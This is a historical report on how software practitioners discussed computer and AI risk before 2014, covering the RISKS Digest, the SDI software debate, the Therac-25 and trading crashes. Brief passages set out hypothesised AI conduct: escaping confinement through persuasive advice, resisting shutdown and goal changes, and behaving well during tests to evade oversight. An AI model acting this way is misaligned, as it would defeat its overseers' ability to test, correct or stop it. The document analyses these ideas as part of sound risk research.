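# How programmers and security engineers talked about AI risk before 2014

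## Who these people were, where they wrote, and what their views are compared with

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, whether through malfunction, through misuse, or because a capable machine pursues something its makers did not want. The best-known case for fearing machines with the wrong goals is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. By then programmers, system administrators and security engineers had been arguing in public about dangerous computers for almost thirty years. Most of them started with missile defences, pharmacy software and viruses rather than AI, and when they turned to intelligent machines they reasoned from what they knew about ordinary computers.

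### Who counts as a technical practitioner

In this report, a technical practitioner is someone who builds, runs or secures computer systems, or writes about them with that training, and does not do AI research. A famous example is Bill Joy, the Unix programmer and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, whose 2000 essay proposed giving up whole lines of research. A more typical example is Martin Moore, who joined an e-mail argument about missile defence in August 1985 and signed as a senior software analyst on an RCA project at Eglin Air Force Base. He had written most of the software for the central computer of the system that destroys stray missiles at Cape Canaveral. His message appeared in RISKS Forum's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985). The same issue included a message from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy knew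 as much about computers as anyone in the argument, but he was an AI researcher, so his views belong to a separate history of what AI researchers thought of their own field.

Some cases are borderline. Academic software engineers such as David Parnas and Nancy Leveson held university posts and published papers, but they count here because they studied why ordinary programs fail and argued with working programmers in the same digests. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT argued alongside them in 1985 but is excluded because he had built ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had made his name in AI before he became one of its critics.

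Programmers who became novelists also count if the machine in the story draws on their training. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, qualifies on both grounds. But one of his essays became a source of the standard argument, so it would be circular to use him as independent support for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky started the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit devoted to what it called Friendly AI (AI designed to keep goals that are good for people). Many LessWrong members wrote software for a living. Many had also read Yudkowsky's essays at length, so their agreement with him is weak evidence of what programmers concluded on their own, and they are more useful as a comparison group.

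### Where they wrote

For the first decade the main venue was the RISKS Digest, an e-mail list that grew out of a political dispute. *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways*, a 2015 post marking the list's thirtieth birthday, reports that in February 1985 Adele Goldberg, president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society of computer professionals, published a letter about humanity's "increasingly critical dependence on the use of computers". According to Garfinkel's 1993 *Wired* profile, *The Dean of Disaster*, some members of the ACM's council wanted the society to condemn the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, as too risky, but the rest refused. As a compromise, Goldberg asked Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, to chair a committee on computers and public policy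 and to open a public forum.

Neumann sent out the first issue on 1 August 1985. The Risks Digest's *Index to Volume 1* (1986) lists 45 issues in the following six months, and by 1993 he was sending two to four a week. He was still the moderator in September 2021, when RISKS Forum's *Risks Digest 32.85* (2021) led with a Tesla on autopilot that had hit a police car. RISKS Forum's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1986) summarises the first volume, which covered missile defence above all, but also worms, password theft, the health effects of computer screens, a robot sentry and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. AI came up in the second issue, when a reader named Art Smith raised a concern about liability that assumed nothing about a program's goals. He asked who would take the blame if a diagnostic program misled a doctor, and whether anyone would write, sell or use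 such a program until the law had an answer.

Nobody knows how many people read RISKS. In 1993 Neumann guessed about 100,000, but added "I have no idea". The way the list was distributed made counting impossible. In *Reason for this meeting*, tytso (1987) posted a copy of the list's instructions at MIT. They asked sites to subscribe a shared bulletin board rather than individual addresses, to save network traffic, so one address could stand for one reader or a whole department. RISKS also ran as a newsgroup, comp.risks, and every issue of the ACM's *Software Engineering Notes* reprinted extracts, according to SRI International's *Risks Forum*.

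Usenet was a system of public discussion boards, called newsgroups, that computers copied to one another. According to the encyclopedia article *Usenet*, two graduate students, Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, conceived it in 1979 and had it running in 1980. Brian Reid of Digital Equipment Corporation estimated its readership by collecting counts from sites that ran a small survey program and scaling them up to the whole network. His *USENET Readership report for Jun 93* (1993) put the readership of comp.lang.c++, a group for users of one programming language, at 110,000, based on 1,911 readers in the sample. An earlier report in the series, *Top 40 Newsgroups in Order by Propagation (Feb 87)* (1987), gave 23,000 for mod.sources, where people posted program code. These tables defined "reader" loosely, counting even people who only paged through a group with the "n" key, according to the note on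 method in BMACLENN (1991), *Usenet, Listserv, and E-Journals*. Neumann's guess would make RISKS about as popular as a major programming group, which is believable, but there is no stronger evidence for it.

System administrators depended on Usenet for their daily work, and their views of computers came partly from reading about one another's failures there. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, even said that without the help Usenet users gave each other, computer systems of the time would "break under the weight of their own complexity". Cryptographers and security engineers had their own mailing lists, including the cypherpunks list, which began in 1992. People on those lists usually discussed intelligent opponents trying to defeat a system, whereas RISKS dealt mostly with accidents.

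The web brought together larger and less close-knit groups. On Slashdot, which opened in 1997, editors posted news items and readers commented on them and scored one another's comments. Its readership was large enough that a link from its front page could knock a small site offline. *The Register*, a British technology paper that began as a newsletter in 1994, employed journalists who knew the industry well and were skeptical of its press releases. MetaFilter, which opened in 1999, was a general-interest site with many technical members. Hacker News followed in 2007, run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Much of the later evidence on software quality and badly stated instructions comes from its threads. Individual engineers also kept blogs, and the security engineer Bruce Schneier's blog was the one other practitioners cited most readily.

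### The standard argument in four steps

By the time Bostrom's book appeared, the case against superintelligent machines had a settled shape. It has four steps.

1. *Superhuman ability*: machines will come to surpass people in all or nearly all intellectual work.
2. *Intelligence explosion*: designing machines is itself intellectual work, so these machines can design better ones, and the rise may be very fast.
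3. *Orthogonality*: great ability does not bring good goals with it.
4. *Instrumental convergence*: most goals give a capable machine reason to protect itself and gather resources.

If all four steps hold and nobody can stop the machine, the likely result is a disaster for people that no one intended. A person can accept some steps and reject others. They might accept that machines could reach superhuman ability but deny the intelligence explosion, or fear a machine that follows foolish orders without believing it will ever outthink its operators.

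The first two steps come from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Good expected it within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, showed that the idea was older than the paper, quoting Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to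 outstrip people before long and then take control, and Good in 1959 on an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in extermination.

Good mentioned control only as a proviso, but Vinge made it central when he spoke at a NASA symposium in 1993. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He considered two ways of controlling it, confinement and built-in rules, and rejected both. He asked his audience to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour whoever left them out. Vinge also allowed that superhuman intelligence might never arrive. If people never learned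 to automate the design of very complex systems, he wrote, the world would end up with powerful hardware and no way to push it further.

People continued to disagree about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. The economist Robin Hanson and LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question at book length in late 2008. The argument for AI risk does not strictly depend on speed, since a slow rise could also end with machines beyond anyone's control. But a slow rise would give people many chances to notice and repair faults, which mattered a lot to engineers because their work consists largely of doing so.

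Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and stated it carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. It depends on the meaning of "intelligence", which Bostrom used for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a particular beach, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not which goals real systems are likely to have, though Bostrom added that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values would. In the argument, the thesis counters the reassuring idea that the intelligence that made a machine dangerous would also make it kind.

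The fourth step is that harmless-looking goals lead to dangerous behaviour. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume the following year, that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, avoid damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word, since it suggests an urge and the argument doesn't require one. A machine with a goal that lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the machine still exists by then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival. It is also more likely to reach the goal if it still has that goal tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. Bostrom listed exceptions, for instance a machine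 that adopts a new goal so that others will trust its promises. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion page to the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, describes the issue as "not malice, but indifference".

Steps 3 and 4 yield only a machine with bad aims, which is alarming only if the machine also has power. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction of the 2014 book, lists that power separately, saying that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to control any resource on earth, including people. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, include it in the first two steps, then object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine that escapes control has the general intelligence of people, who can examine their goals and sometimes give them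 up, while the machine that counts sand forever is intelligent only in being good at reaching goals it never questions. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Bostrom's remarks on guarding goals partly answer this objection, because a machine that examined its goals would judge any change by the goals it already had. Whether that answer is enough depends on how closely a machine's reflection would resemble a person's, which neither side has shown.

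### The limits of forum evidence

Moore signed with a job title, an employer and a postal address. That was common in 1985, when most people on the network were there through work or a university, but it later became rare. A Slashdot user could post as "Anonymous Coward", and a Hacker News account needed only a username and a password. When a commenter on those sites cites twenty years of programming experience, readers usually can't verify it.

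The people who wrote don't represent the people who read, either. Reid's table shows 1,896 messages in comp.lang.c++ in a month and an estimated 110,000 readers, so even if nobody posted twice, fewer than 2% of readers wrote anything. Packer (1990), in *Some Usenet statistics*, followed 3,176 people who posted during two weeks of December 1989 and found that the group with the most contributors, one for Macintosh users, had 244. A few energetic people could set the tone of a group that size, and on a moderated list such as RISKS, the editor's judgement also influenced the discussion.

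A lack of discussion is just as hard to interpret. In the second issue of RISKS, a subscriber named Scott Rose remarked that nobody had written in about a recent failure at the air traffic control centre in Aurora, Illinois, where a cut cable had led to several close calls. National newspapers had covered it. Rose suspected that each reader had assumed a dozen others would report it. Practitioners may have stayed silent for the same reason on other subjects they seem to have ignored.

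The archives are also incomplete. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first tried out many of their ideas on the extropians list, founded in 1991, but its early discussions are private by agreement among the subscribers. Muehlhauser, who collected what he could, gave 1998 as the year the public record starts. After a reader pointed out that the files also held posts from 1996 and 1997, he conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. A dated post can show that somebody held a view and how they reasoned, but not whether anyone held it earlier or how many agreed.

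The closest source for numbers of that kind is LessWrong's survey of its own readers. *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports 1,090 responses. About a third (366) came from people classed as computer scientists, and another 43 came from people who worked in AI. Asked which threat to humanity they feared most, respondents answered as follows.

| Threat | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 17.8% |
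| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5% |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9% |
| Ecological collapse | 145 | 13.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 8.2% |
| Asteroids | 46 | 4.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 4.2% |

LessWrong used "unfriendly AI" to mean AI whose goals are not safe for people. The site's founder had spent a decade warning about it, but five in six respondents did not put it first. The fourteen-vote gap between first and second place means little, because respondents chose whether to take part and only 519 of them could be shown to have ever posted. A reader's reanalysis of 822 of the responses was more informative. It found that people with stronger ties to the site, measured by time spent there, essays read and votes received, were more likely to choose AI. Either the essays persuaded them or people who were already persuaded stayed longest, and the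 survey data are not enough to tell which. The site's readers also overlapped with the wider programming world. Of the 134 people who named the blog or site that had led them to LessWrong, 11 named Hacker News.

People who studied catastrophe professionally seemed to rank the dangers differently from LessWrong users. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, polled attendees at a conference in Oxford, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and 2% from an engineered pandemic. For a disaster that kills at least a billion people, though, the same group put the pandemic at 10% and AI at 5%. Because the ranking depends on the size of the disaster, the difference between the two groups may partly reflect how each understood the question.

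## Faulty software in charge of weapons, medicine and markets

The first danger that practitioners argued about was faulty software with authority over a weapon, a medical machine or a large sum of money. Such a program is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and testing removes many of its errors but misses others. When one of the remaining errors comes up, people have too little time to notice it and step in before the program does harm. This can happen even if the program has no intelligence or goals of its own.

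### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria, gave the fullest version of this account. He had helped develop the combat software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. In 1985 the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative appointed him to a nine-member panel on battle-management computing at $1,000 a day, according to Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. He attended the first meeting and resigned on 28 June. His resignation letter came with eight short essays, which the ACM's magazine reprinted that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. In them, Parnas (1985) stressed that he did not object to weapons work in general.

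The shield's software would have had to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon, aim it, check for a hit and aim again. Parnas first asked why software in general is less reliable than other engineering products. In an amplifier, a small change in the input makes a small change in the output, so a limited number of measurements covers everything in between. This doesn't hold for digital systems, where one changed bit can send a program down a different path. Early digital devices had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has a huge number of states but consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one copy exhaustively. Software has too many states to test and lacks this repetition. A program with only 100 independent on-off variables has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, and a machine that tested a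 billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all.

Most software works because programming is, in David Parnas's words, "a trial and error craft". Companies release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy management, and users then find more. The armed forces also debugged software in the field. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

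The missile shield would never get this period of repair, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it, and a real attack might last half an hour, too short a time to fix anything. James Fletcher, who led the original study of the project, thought adequate testing would take fifty million debugging runs, according to Peace Magazine's *Star Wars*. Soviet engineers would also choose the decoys, so American programmers couldn't know in advance what their software had to recognise. Engineers sometimes build systems that keep working when parts fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear attack: past experience showed which failures to expect, component failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

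Supporters of SDI hoped that new technology would solve its software problem. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office had said that human programmers could not write the software, so AI would have to write and debug it. Parnas thought people used "AI" to mean two things. Some meant any computer solution to a problem that once needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of that kind, but each program used ordinary scientific methods suited to its own problem, and he found no general technique to borrow. Others meant rule-based programming, in which researchers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode the answers. He called this approach dangerous because the experts' rules turn out to be incomplete and inconsistent, and programmers deal with each failure by adding another rule, until nobody can predict what the program will do. Parnas had read that its standard success story,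 a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, had become a maintenance nightmare. Rule-based programming also needs an expert to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

He was no more hopeful about automatic programming, in which a person states what they want and the computer writes the program. In the 1940s the term had meant software that punched the right holes in paper tape, and later it meant compilers for languages such as FORTRAN. He wrote that it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language". Someone would still have to specify what the program should do, and people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs.

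The remaining hope was verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while estimates for the shield ran to ten million. Even if a program of any size could be proved to meet its specification, the specification itself might be wrong or incomplete. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, developed this point in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war (Smith 1985). He argued that a proof connects a program to a model of the world, and that no proof can show that the model fits the world. One of his examples was the American early-warning system that mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack in 1960. A program can meet its specification and still make that mistake if the specification doesn't account for the moon.

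Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and added, "I don't expect the next 20 years of research to change that fact."

### McCarthy's reply

The AI researcher John McCarthy objected to critics of the shield who invoked the authority of computer science. He took no position on whether the shield was feasible, though he hoped it was. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft dated 7 August, he argued that no principle of the field rules out 10 million correct lines of code, or 100 million. His main example was AT&T's telephone switching software. According to *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts from ten days earlier, the software had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. The drafts put its length at about 10 million instructions and the later statement at close to 50 million lines. Though the figures were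 loose, the example still showed that a very large program could work without a full rehearsal. For the shield, McCarthy proposed computer-checked proofs and simulations harsher than any expected attack. He added that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attacker.

McCarthy suspected that his opponents disliked American defence policy and had gone looking for arguments. Parnas replied in the second issue of RISKS that McCarthy was criticising a paper he had not read. Parnas had claimed only that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged", not that nobody could write the program. McCarthy had admitted in the same exchange that he didn't know the literature on software engineering.

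McCarthy's view that a working program might be possible was compatible with Parnas's view that its owners might have no good reason to trust it. They disagreed about what evidence could replace experience in use. Simulation was a weak substitute in this case because it would contain the designers' guesses about Soviet weapons, and those guesses were the main thing in doubt.

Martin Moore's missile-destruct software at Cape Canaveral was a better counterexample. Moore told RISKS Forum that he considered the risk of failure acceptably low, even though a full test would have meant blowing up a missile for practice. But his program did a much narrower job, and nobody was trying to fool it. Parnas made a similar point before a Senate subcommittee that December. After Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as a system more reliable than its parts, Parnas answered that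 the network had been in heavy use for years and faced no enemy trying to make it fail (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

*"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer 2002), a guide for teaching the dispute, compared six complex systems by properties that make software hard to design and test, such as real-time deadlines, sensor data gathered in uncontrolled conditions and an intelligent adversary. Only the missile shield had all of them, and a fighter jet came closest. In a 1985 debate at MIT, Chuck Seitz, a panel member who had not resigned, argued that a hierarchical design would make the software manageable. Bowyer judged that Seitz had shown how someone might build the system but not how to test it.

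The panel had already conceded much of this in private. Jim Horning, a software researcher who spent a day with its members in August 1985, told RISKS that they accepted Parnas's view of the original design. They agreed that AI, automatic programming and verification combined would not produce the software, and they hoped instead to change the problem into one they could solve. Parnas therefore had the stronger technical argument. His conclusion that the money would be wasted was more open to dispute, because the shield, which the United States never built, might have made an attacker hesitate even if its owners didn't trust it.

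### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which sponsored the MIT debate, organised much of the opposition to military computing. It grew out of a discussion group that Xerox and Stanford computer scientists started on an internal message system in October 1981, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how CPSR's early members read military planning documents and wrote technical critiques of what computers could do in battle.

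One project they criticized was the Strategic Computing Program, a $600 million plan by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to apply AI to weapons. It included an unmanned land vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Severo Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman assessed the program for CPSR in Computers and People (1985). They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not foresee, and should not make decisions where a mistake would be devastating.

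Jonathan Jacky, a programmer in Seattle, took the case to a wider public with a June 1985 article in *The Atlantic*. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later collection of these writings, he says he believes the article was the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for missile defence. His longer 1987 chapter on the Strategic Computing Program described what happened when DARPA, long a generous supporter of general research, began asking for weapons, and it criticised the computer scientists who made excuses for the plan. Both pieces also reported extravagant predictions for AI, which encouraged officials to give programs authority that the programs' record did not justify.

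Clifford Johnson, a London computer professional advised by CPSR, sued the US Secretary of Defense in February 1984 over launch on warning, the capability to fire nuclear missiles on an electronic warning before anyone has confirmed an attack. He argued that the capability unconstitutionally handed over Congress's power to declare war. RISKS printed his case in 1985 under the heading "Can a computer declare war?"

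### Suing an expert system

The AI discussed in RISKS was usually an expert system, a program that stores specialists' rules and applies them to a case to give advice. Industry was using several hundred of them in the mid-1980s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems Wall*. One at the Campbell Soup Company diagnosed faults in the cookers that sterilised canned food.

In December 1987 AIList (1987), a digest for people working on AI, quoted a puzzle by Barry Stevens. A respected company builds a software financial adviser with the help of leading experts and tests it exhaustively. On the Friday before the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, the program advises a customer named Joe to put everything he has into shares, explaining that the market has been going up for five years and that there are no problems in sight. Stevens asked whom Joe could sue. Stephen Smoliar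 replied that any real product would come with a disclaimer, and that if Joe would accept such an explanation from a human adviser, he deserved his losses.

The argument continued over several issues of RISKS. Jerry Leichter found it disturbing that technically educated people thought the question interesting at all, because it showed how much they trusted computers. Most of the replies in RISKS Forum's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems* (1987) took the question seriously. George Cole, a lawyer, expected the victim's lawyer to name everybody involved as a defendant, because the law was unclear about who was liable. He cited a 1973 case in which a statistical firm's miscalculation had left a Minnesota school under-insured when it burned down, and the court allowed the school district to sue for negligence.

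Bjorn Freeman-Benson rejected the comparison between an expert system and a book that gives bad advice, because a book is passive and an expert system might act for its user, for example by steering a car. William Brown imagined an adviser for hospital emergency rooms that would give the night-shift doctor the knowledge of twenty specialists. The doctor would have no time to check its advice, and sooner or later an incomplete answer would kill someone. William Swan had already met a harmless case of incomplete advice. A photocopier with a built-in manual told him to remove paper from the "duplexor", and its help button repeated the instruction without saying what a duplexor was. He thought the gap would have been visible in a printed manual but was hidden in the machine.

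Freeman-Benson's car and Brown's emergency room already involve a program with authority and a person with no time to intervene. The writers asked who would pay, but none asked whether the program might have goals of its own. Neumann had joked about that idea in 1985. After a tabloid-style item about a jealous computer that electrocuted its maker, he wrote that anyone who believed AI could write many millions of lines of correct code might as well believe in the jealousy.

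The same approach carried over to weapons. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which had an advanced computerised combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. In the RISKS discussion *Expert systems in combat*, Horn (1990) argued that international law made civilians responsible for identifying themselves. A real case resembling Stevens's puzzle about Joe came later. An AI-directed fund began live trading in December 2017 and soon lost the investor VWM about $22 million. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* discusses the resulting dispute between VWM and the fund's manager, Tyndaris, over who was liable.

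### The Therac-25

George Bray, a reader of the 1987 exchange, pointed out that software had already killed people. He meant the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Writing from memory, he described an error that appeared when operators used the up-arrow key to correct what they had typed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the standard investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, largely confirms his description.

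The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using roughly 100 times the usual current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the machine used the X-ray current while the turntable was in the electron position, the raw beam would hit the patient. Earlier models had independent hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software, which one person had written over several years.

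On 21 March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray where the prescription called for electrons. She changed the letter to "e" and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of an error in how parts of the program shared information, it could miss a correction typed during that time. The screen showed electrons and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

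The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Investigators estimated that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, or 92 to 139 times too much. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose was too small. The operator was used to frequent minor faults, so she pressed the key to proceed and the beam fired again. The patient died that September. On 11 April the same error gave a second patient at the clinic a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then practised until they could reproduce the error, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

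A different error caused an accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up the program repeatedly added one to a counter that could hold only the numbers 0 to 255, and it treated zero as a sign that the turntable's position needed no check. The counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and if the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the machine skipped the check. The patient should have received 86 rads in total but received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 more.

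Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects. In a 1983 safety analysis that left out software errors, the manufacturer had put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch and said its repair had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

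Bray thought the error came from an unforeseen interaction that would be very hard to eliminate, and that much of the world's software had similar ones. Leveson and Turner instead blamed poor design, overconfidence and the removal of independent safeguards, and warned against attributing the accidents to individual bugs. The older Therac-20 supports their view. It had the same editing error, but its hardware blew a fuse and shut the machine down before anyone got hurt.

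Jacky was in a good position to appreciate this because he worked on radiation therapy software at the University of Washington. He later wrote about the Therac-25 and helped develop the control program for a neutron therapy machine.

### Automated trading

The crash that ruined the imaginary Joe took 22.6% off the Dow Jones index of American shares in one day. Many people blamed computers. *Case Study*, a student project at Stanford University, concluded that computers had made the crash worse but that automated trading had not caused it. Michael Wade, a programmer at Virginia Tech, wrote in a November 1987 issue of *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems* that the trading programs had each behaved correctly "within their own environment", but that their designers had not understood how the programs would affect one another. He concluded that certifying every part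 of a system does not certify the whole.

His description fits the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 even better. According to a joint report by two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one fourteen-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market. Trading in some individual shares broke down, with deals at a penny and at $100,000. Futures prices began to recover after an exchange safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds.

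Eric Hunsader, a programmer whose company Nanex sold market data, published his own analysis that June. He found that price quotes from the New York Stock Exchange had been running late. The exchange stamped each quote with the time it left the queue, so old prices looked current and trading programs could not detect the delay. The regulators gave this less weight than the large sale. Neither analysis identified Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. How much he contributed is still in dispute, but he was the kind of adversary Parnas had worried about.

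Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 was simpler. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new trading code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused an old software flag, which on the eighth server switched on a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Programmers had since moved the code that signalled when an order was complete and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Within days, Hunsader's company, Nanex, guessed that Knight had released a test program onto the live market. Nanex had the details wrong but was right that a program was trading with no sensible condition for stopping.

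Knight's staff had time to intervene. An internal system sent 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Later, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there too. The Tyler operator had also seen a warning and carried on. In both cases people could have stopped the machine but misunderstood what it was doing, so more time alone might not have helped.

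### Comparison with the standard argument

None of these cases depends on any of the standard argument's four steps. The Therac-25 was not superhuman, could not improve itself and had no goals. This makes the practitioners' account much easier to defend, since faulty software had already harmed people by 1986. But it also limits the scale of disaster the account can explain. The harm a faulty program does depends on what people have connected it to, so only the nuclear cases threatened whole populations.

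The remedies differ for the same reason. Practitioners recommended realistic testing, redundancy and a human override, each with known weaknesses. Redundancy, for example, works best when the parts fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs do, by having 27 programmers each write software for a simple missile-defence problem. Across a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These remedies can fail, but a faulty program does not act to defeat them. In the standard argument about AI risk, a capable machine has reason to behave well during tests and to keep people from switching it off, so testing and overrides become unreliable when they are most needed.

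### Parnas's doubts after forty years

Parnas was wrong about automatic programming. He expected computers to produce useful programs only from descriptions that were already close to algorithms, but AI systems now write large amounts of working code from ordinary English. Major Worden's prediction that AI would write and debug software no longer sounds foolish.

For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 AI models 80 coding tasks in which a known type of security flaw could arise, and 45% of the results contained one. Newer models wrote valid code more often, but their code was not noticeably safer. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would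 have rejected roughly half. The fixes came from models released up to late 2025, and current models are considerably better, but the result still supports Parnas's view that passing the available tests is limited evidence of quality.

Parnas's doubts about the size of proofs have held up least well. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, many times longer than anything Parnas had seen verified. The proof took years of expert labour, which AI may now greatly reduce. In 2025 the best model that Zhe Ye and colleagues tested on their benchmark *VERINA* could prove fewer than one in twenty small programs correct on its first attempt, but by late 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. McCarthy's hope that computers would check the proofs of large programs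 looks far more reasonable now than it did in 1985.

But a proof checker still accepts whatever specification it receives. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs. The proofs held for the parts they covered, and the bugs came from wrong assumptions, including mistakes in specifications and in the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world. In the *VERINA* tests, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification only about half the time. Better provers will not detect that the moon is missing from a specification, and much of what a missile shield's specification should include would still be known only to the enemy.

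## Programs that break into other computers and spread

Security engineers worried about a different danger, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. They pointed out that many computers run the same software and share its flaws. A program can find and use those flaws without anyone directing it. It can use each computer it enters to break into more, so it can spread faster than people can respond. Some of the computers it reaches will control something important, such as a bank's payments or a power station.

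This account doesn't require the program to be intelligent. A person writes and releases it, and how far it spreads depends on how well other people have maintained their machines. Engineers developed the account over about thirty years, largely from past incidents.

### The Xerox worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a person's help. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, which moved itself around the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that also copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, found and deleted the copies.

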